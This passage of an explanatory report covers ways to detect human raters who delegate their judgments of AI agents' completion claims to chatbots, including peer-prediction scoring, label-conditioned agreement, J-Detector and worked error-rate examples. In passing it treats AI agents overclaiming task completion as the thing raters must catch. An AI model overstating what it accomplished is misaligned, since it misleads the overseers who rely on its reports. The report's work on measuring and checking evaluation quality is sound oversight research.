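A wrong flag can make a rater lose pay or their job, while the developer only has to pay for another verdict. Conferences and platforms have nonetheless been cautious about acting on flags. ICLR used detectors only to choose which reviews to examine, and required concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references, before punishing anyone. Prolific says that the techniques it recommends for discouraging AI use are not alone grounds for rejecting a participant's work. A developer can likewise use flags to choose which verdicts to recheck, and ask raters for an explanation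 before taking action against them.

Text classifiers can be particularly prone to mistaking non-native writers' work for machine-written text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) restates a well-known 2023 finding that detectors classified more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers as machine-written but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged more of the American essays when their vocabulary was simplified and fewer of the non-native essays when theirs was enriched, so they were probably reacting to plain, predictable wording.

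Newer detectors make fewer mistakes overall, but Jabarian and Imas compared genres and text lengths, not native and non-native writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a report by Turnitin, which sells a detector, that found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. Most rationales are shorter than that. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for a chatbot's. A rater who is wrongly flagged has little chance of disproving it, because a detector gives a score without evidence anyone can check.

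Behavioural monitoring avoids judging a rater's English but can intrude on their privacy. CloudResearch advertises screen recording that captures the use of translation apps in real time, but a non-native speaker may use one just to understand the instructions. Many raters work on their own computers, where a recording may also capture private messages. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* warns that methods based on IP addresses need careful review under EU data protection rules.

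Raters who depend on the income can't easily refuse monitoring, so their consent means less than a volunteer's. They should at least know what the developer records and what a flag can lead to. Full disclosure would make the checks less effective, because workers adapt to the ones they know about. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues recommend varying the tests for this reason. A developer can name the kinds of data it collects without publishing each test or threshold.

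Logging which parts of the record a rater opened is less intrusive than most of these methods. The rating tool records this data, so the developer doesn't need to see the rest of the rater's screen or judge how the rater writes.

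## Detecting delegation from the ratings alone

A rater who clicks "complete" or "not complete" submits no text that could be classified as human or AI writing, and a developer who buys ratings from a vendor may have no log of how the rater worked. Researchers know little about delegation in such tasks. The survey in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* asked researchers about crowdworkers' chatbot use only if their participants had written free text. But when several raters judge the same items, the developer can use statistical methods to look for signs of delegation in how their verdicts match.

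### Scoring raters against their peers

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, is a family of methods for scoring raters when nobody knows the right answers. Each rater's score depends on how well their answers predict or match other raters' answers on the same items.

Plain agreement is a poor score because answers often match by chance. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, proposed the correlated agreement mechanism, which subtracts chance agreement. A rater gains a point when their verdict matches a peer's on the same item, and loses a point when it matches the peer's verdict on a different item. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the average is

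score = P(match on the same item) − P(match on different items).

Cohen's kappa is based on the difference between how often two raters agree on the same item and how often they would agree by chance. A rater who always gives the same answer agrees with peers equally often in both cases and scores 0. Shnayder and colleagues prove that when payments are based on this kind of difference, raters earn at least as much in expectation by reporting honestly as in any other equilibrium, and those who skip the work earn strictly less. But the proof assumes that each rater's only information about an item comes from their own reading of it.

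### Why a shared chatbot defeats peer prediction

A chatbot gives raters a second source that they can all share. Suppose raters judge 1,000 completion claims. A chatbot flags 200, of which 100 are overclaims, and passes 800, of which 160 are overclaims. Diligent raters flag 60% of overclaims and 5% of true claims, and make their errors independently.

Two diligent raters then have a correlated agreement score of 0.116. Two raters who copy the chatbot always match on the same item and would match on different items 68% of the time, so they score 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. A diligent rater paired with a delegating one scores 0.053. If more than about 19% of a rater's peers delegate to this chatbot, the rater scores higher by copying it too than by reading the records.

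Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, described this problem before chatbots were common. Their example was students who grade one another's essays and can judge by length or grammatical mistakes instead of reading for content. They prove that if a scoring method uses only the raters' reports, with no prior knowledge of how their information is related, it can't guarantee that careful work is the equilibrium with the highest reward. Such a method can't distinguish the information it is supposed to reward from anything else the raters can all see.

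### Comparing items with the same model label

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang and colleagues get around this by having the developer use a language model to judge the items too, then comparing raters only on items that the model gave the same label. Within such a group, a rater who copies the model always gives the same answer and therefore can't match peers more often than by chance. The paper dates from June 2025 and appeared at NeurIPS later that year as *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*.

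On the 800 reports that the chatbot passes, two diligent raters both flag 7.4% and both pass 75.4%, so they agree on 82.8%. A delegating rater passes all 800 and a diligent rater passes 84%, so they agree on 84%. By plain agreement, the delegating rater looks slightly better. But if two diligent raters rated different reports, their ratings would match 73.1% of the time (0.16² + 0.84²), and subtracting this from 82.8% gives them a score of 0.097. A delegating rater would match a diligent one 84% of the time even on different reports, and so scores 0.

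The algorithm, which Zhang and colleagues call the conditioned correlated agreement mechanism, works as follows:

1. A language model labels all the items, or a sample of them, and the developer groups the items by label.
2. For each item that a rater judged, the algorithm picks a random peer who judged the same item and adds a point if their answers agree.
3. It then picks an item with the same model label from among those the peer judged, and subtracts a point if the rater's answer on the first item agrees with the peer's answer on this one.
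4. It averages the points within each group, multiplies each average by the share of all items with that label, and adds up the results.

If *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ are the verdicts of two raters and *Z* is the model's label, the expected score for pass-or-fail verdicts is

The excess agreement between raters *i* and *j*, whose ratings are *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ, is Σₖ P(*Z* = *k*) × [P(*X*ᵢ = *X*ⱼ | *Z* = *k*) − Σₕ P(*X*ᵢ = *h* | *Z* = *k*) P(*X*ⱼ = *h* | *Z* = *k*)]. For each value of *Z*, the term in brackets is the probability that the two ratings match, minus the probability that they would match if they were independent given *Z*. The sum averages this difference over the values of *Z*, weighted by their probabilities.

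With more than two possible answers, "agree" need not mean "give the same answer". On a five-point scale, 3 and 4 may often go together. The algorithm therefore computes

Δ(*h*, *l*, *k*) = P(*h*, *l* | *k*) − P(*h* | *k*) P(*l* | *k*)

for every pair of answers *h* and *l* and every model label *k*, and counts the pair as agreement if Δ is positive.

The table compares the two scores for all 1,000 reports in the example.

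| Pair of raters | Ordinary correlated agreement | Conditioned on the model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Both diligent | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| One diligent, one delegating | 0.053 | 0 |
| Both delegating | 0.320 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the conditioned score as a form of mutual information, which measures how much one rater's answer reveals about another's beyond what the model's label already does. Their formula adds up the absolute values of Δ and gives exactly twice the algorithm's score (0.194 instead of 0.097 for the 800 reports). Doubling the scores doesn't change the ranking of raters, but a developer who sets a threshold should know which version the software computes.

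### Which assumptions held

The strongest guarantee requires that a developer who knows the model's label can learn almost nothing more from a delegating rater's answer, either about the truth or about other delegating raters' answers. Raters can then gain only a little by using a chatbot in any way, including mixing its answer with their own.

A weaker assumption is enough when raters do some items honestly and copy or guess the rest. Among items with the same model label, agreement beyond chance must be higher between two careful raters than between two delegating raters or between a careful rater and a delegating one.

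To test these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues had five models label items from real crowdsourcing projects three times each and compared the models' answers with human raters' answers. The strong assumption generally failed. A model's answers vary from run to run, and even two runs of the same model remained correlated after the researchers conditioned on a third. The weak assumption generally held when the developer's labels came from the same model that the delegating raters used.

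The one exception involved GPT-4, the strongest of the five models. In comparisons of two chatbot answers, ratings from two GPT-4 runs shared more information after conditioning (0.256 by the paper's formula) than ratings from two people did (0.225). Without conditioning, GPT-4's ratings also shared more information with those of human raters than two experts' ratings shared with each other. Stronger models may be harder to tell from careful people, although one exception is little evidence for a trend.

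If the developer's model differs from the raters' chatbot, conditioning removes less of the shared information. Suppose that, among the 800 reports the developer's model passes, the raters' chatbot flags 30% of the overclaims and 5% of the true claims. Two raters who copy this chatbot score 0.18 on these reports, nearly twice the score of two diligent raters, so the developer would reward the delegating raters it is trying to detect.

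Zhang and colleagues suggest computing each rater's score separately with labels from each model that raters might use, and keeping the lowest. A careful rater should score reasonably well whichever model the developer uses, while a delegating rater should score badly with at least one. In a test where delegating raters chose between two models at random, this gave the most reliable results of the methods they compared. But the developer's labels came from the same two models, so the test doesn't cover raters who use a model the developer has overlooked.

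### Finding simulated cheaters

No public dataset records which raters delegated, so Zhang and colleagues created delegating raters by replacing some people's answers in two datasets. In the first, MTurk workers judged whether 3,459 comments on political news were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment and about 73 comments per worker. In the second, people recruited on Prolific compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Each pair had verdicts from two ordinary raters and two experts, with about 180 pairs per rater.

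The researchers replaced up to 20% of the raters with copies of a language model's answers, up to another 20% with random answers, and up to another 20% with raters who gave the most common answer nine times out of ten. They repeated this with 50 random mixtures for each share of language model copies. The table gives the average AUROC for telling all three kinds of cheater from the original raters when the copied answers came from GPT-4.

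| Method | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Agreement against the model | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Estimated error rates | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Conditioned correlated agreement | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

"Agreement against the model" counts only cases where two raters give the same answer and the model gives a different one. "Estimated error rates" is a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating how often each rater gets them wrong.

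Conditioning has a small advantage on the first three tasks and a large one on preferences. In the worst tenth of preference mixtures, its AUROC was 0.77 or lower, while the other methods scored 0.45 or lower and tended to rank cheaters above honest raters. For a developer who doesn't know how many raters delegate, conditioning's reliability matters more than its better average.

The 0.85 on preferences also covers raters who answered at random or nearly always gave the same answer, so it doesn't measure how well the method detects delegation in particular. The large advantage appeared only with GPT-4. When the copied answers came from GPT-3.5, Mistral, Gemma or Phi, estimating error rates did as well or slightly better on preferences (0.92 to 0.97, against 0.91 to 0.93 for conditioning). These older or smaller models probably disagreed with people so often that raters who copied them looked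 like ordinary bad raters. Across all 20 combinations of model and task, conditioning was best or joint best in 15, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.94.

Even at 0.85, a detector would make many mistakes. If the scores of cheaters and honest raters followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest raters would catch about 43% of cheaters. With 100 cheaters among 1,000 raters, the developer would flag about 43 cheaters and 45 honest raters. The true error rate for honest raters may be somewhat lower because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, some of the original raters may have cheated too.

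The developer doesn't have to run the model on every item. When 15% of raters copied a language model, the model's labels for half of the items were enough to outperform ordinary correlated agreement in all but one case. Labels for 20% of the items could be enough where people and the model clearly differed.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of their method for written answers, using reviews of 500 conference papers. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 scores for whether it praised or criticised aspects such as novelty or clarity. The researchers removed what each review shared with a machine-written one before comparing reviewers. This worked better than comparing the reviews directly, though they call it preliminary. For agent reports, a similar comparison might distinguish raters who had a chatbot polish their own reasons from raters who copied the chatbot's reasons.

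### Learning what machine verdicts look like

Another way to find delegation is to train a classifier on verdicts known to come from people or from language models. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called J-Detector. It combines a judge's scores with features of the judged text, such as length, complexity and confident phrasing, because language models tend to reward these more than people do. Unlike peer prediction, this requires only one rater per item.

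J-Detector was almost perfect on groups of four verdicts by the same judge when each verdict had several scores, such as separate ratings of a conference paper's soundness and novelty. When judges only said which of two answers was better and by how much, its AUROC fell to between 0.73 and 0.77. Merging the degrees of preference on that task reduced its F1 score from 0.73 to 0.58, and a single pass-or-fail verdict is at least as coarse as those merged ratings.

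Detection improved with more verdicts from each judge. On the same task, F1 rose from 0.64 for a single verdict to 0.85 for groups of 16. Mixing judgments from several models made detection much harder, reducing F1 on one dataset from 0.998 to 0.669. Models whose answers people prefer were also harder to detect, so raters who use them are less likely to be caught.

J-Detector needs verdicts that the developer knows came from humans, so for agent logs the developer would first have to pay supervised raters. It could also flag honest but hurried raters as chatbots if confident closing messages sway their scores as much as they sway a language model's. A simpler test, which compares a rater's scores with one language model's, did no better than chance, but Li and colleagues tried it with a small open model that may not have resembled the judges they were trying to detect.

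### Applying this to overclaims

The conditioned score depends on how many overclaims remain among the reports the model passes. If their share is *π* and two raters make independent errors, with catch rates *c*₁ and *c*₂ and false-alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the score on these reports is

2*π*(1 − *π*)(*c*₁ − *f*₁)(*c*₂ − *f*₂).

With *π* = 20% and the diligent raters from the example, this gives 0.097. If the algorithm uses one peer and one comparison item for each report, the score of a rater who has judged 100 such reports has a standard error of about 0.05. A threshold halfway between 0 and 0.097 would wrongly flag about 17% of diligent raters and miss about 17% of delegating ones. With 400 reports, both error rates fall to about 3%. Pisupati and colleagues reported 20 minutes per customer-service trajectory, and at that rate 100 reports take 33 hours. Averaging over more peers and comparison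 items would reduce the number of reports needed.

A better model leaves fewer overclaims for the raters to find. In tests by Yang, He and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra with a detailed prompt caught 87% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful ones. If 20% of all reports contained overclaims and a model did equally well on them, about 3% of the reports it passed would be false. The diligent raters' score would fall to 0.018, and reaching the 17% error rates would take about 1,400 reports per rater instead of 100. Delegating to such a model would also do less harm, but only if raters used a prompt as good as the developer's.

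Some diligent raters would look like delegating ones. On the 800 reports, a rater who finds most overclaims but only 15% of those the model misses scores 0.018 when paired with a diligent peer, close to the 0 scored by a rater who copies the model. This could easily happen if the same confident wording misleads both people and models. Honest raters who misunderstand the guidelines in the same way would get higher scores, because any agreement that the model's label doesn't explain raises the score, even when the raters are wrong.

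How much knowledge people have that a model lacks also varies by task. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could pass as one more annotator. The model could for film ratings (*p* = 0.004, where a low value supports equivalence), but the test did not establish this for PolitiFact's data on political claims (*p* = 0.155). Checking a completion claim is closer to the second task, which is mildly encouraging for detecting delegation.

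In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. A developer therefore shouldn't treat disagreement with a model as a sign of careful work, since an inattentive rater will disagree with it too.

Raters who combine their own judgment with the chatbot's are harder to classify. The table gives their conditioned scores on the 1,000 reports when all their peers are diligent.

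| How the rater works | Score |
|---|---|
| Reads every record, never asks the chatbot | 0.108 |
| Reads every record and also flags whatever the chatbot flags | 0.077 |
| Copies the chatbot on one item in three | 0.072 |
| Reads only the records that the chatbot flags | 0.030 |
| Always copies the chatbot | 0 |

The second rater read all 1,000 records and the third rater skipped one in three, but their scores are almost the same. Zhang and colleagues also prove that mixing can sometimes earn more than honest reporting if delegating raters' answers remain correlated after conditioning, and they found this correlation in their data. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggested labels strongly influence attentive annotators, so if the developer openly shows raters a model's verdict, the method would penalize many of them for accepting it.

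The method also needs enough honest peers. Comparing a rater with a peer who delegates doesn't show whether the rater read the record, so if half of a diligent rater's peers delegate, the rater's expected score is halved. If everyone delegates, everyone scores about 0. The simulations included at most 20% language model users, while Xu and Malkin suspected chatbot use by 84% of their MTurk participants. The method can't be applied where only one person judges each item, as with most of the trajectories in *Counsel*, so a developer would have to pay more than one person to judge at least some items.

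Nobody appears to have tested the method on raters who really delegated, or on judgments of agents' work. In 2026, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, and *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* adapted it to federated learning, in which several parties train a model together. A first test on agent reports would need fairly few resources. A developer could ask some raters to delegate and others to work under supervision, give both groups reports that have state checks, and see whether their scores differ.

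Until then, a low score is a reason to recheck some of a rater's verdicts, but not to dismiss the rater. The score may also be a poor basis for pay. Gao and colleagues compared peer prediction backed by occasional trusted evaluations with a simpler scheme. The simpler scheme pays raters for matching a trusted evaluation when there is one, and a fixed amount otherwise. They found that it makes careful work a rater's best choice whatever the other raters do, and that it needs fewer trusted evaluations than the peer-prediction methods they examined. For completion claims, the trusted evaluations could come from state checks, which a shared chatbot can't influence.
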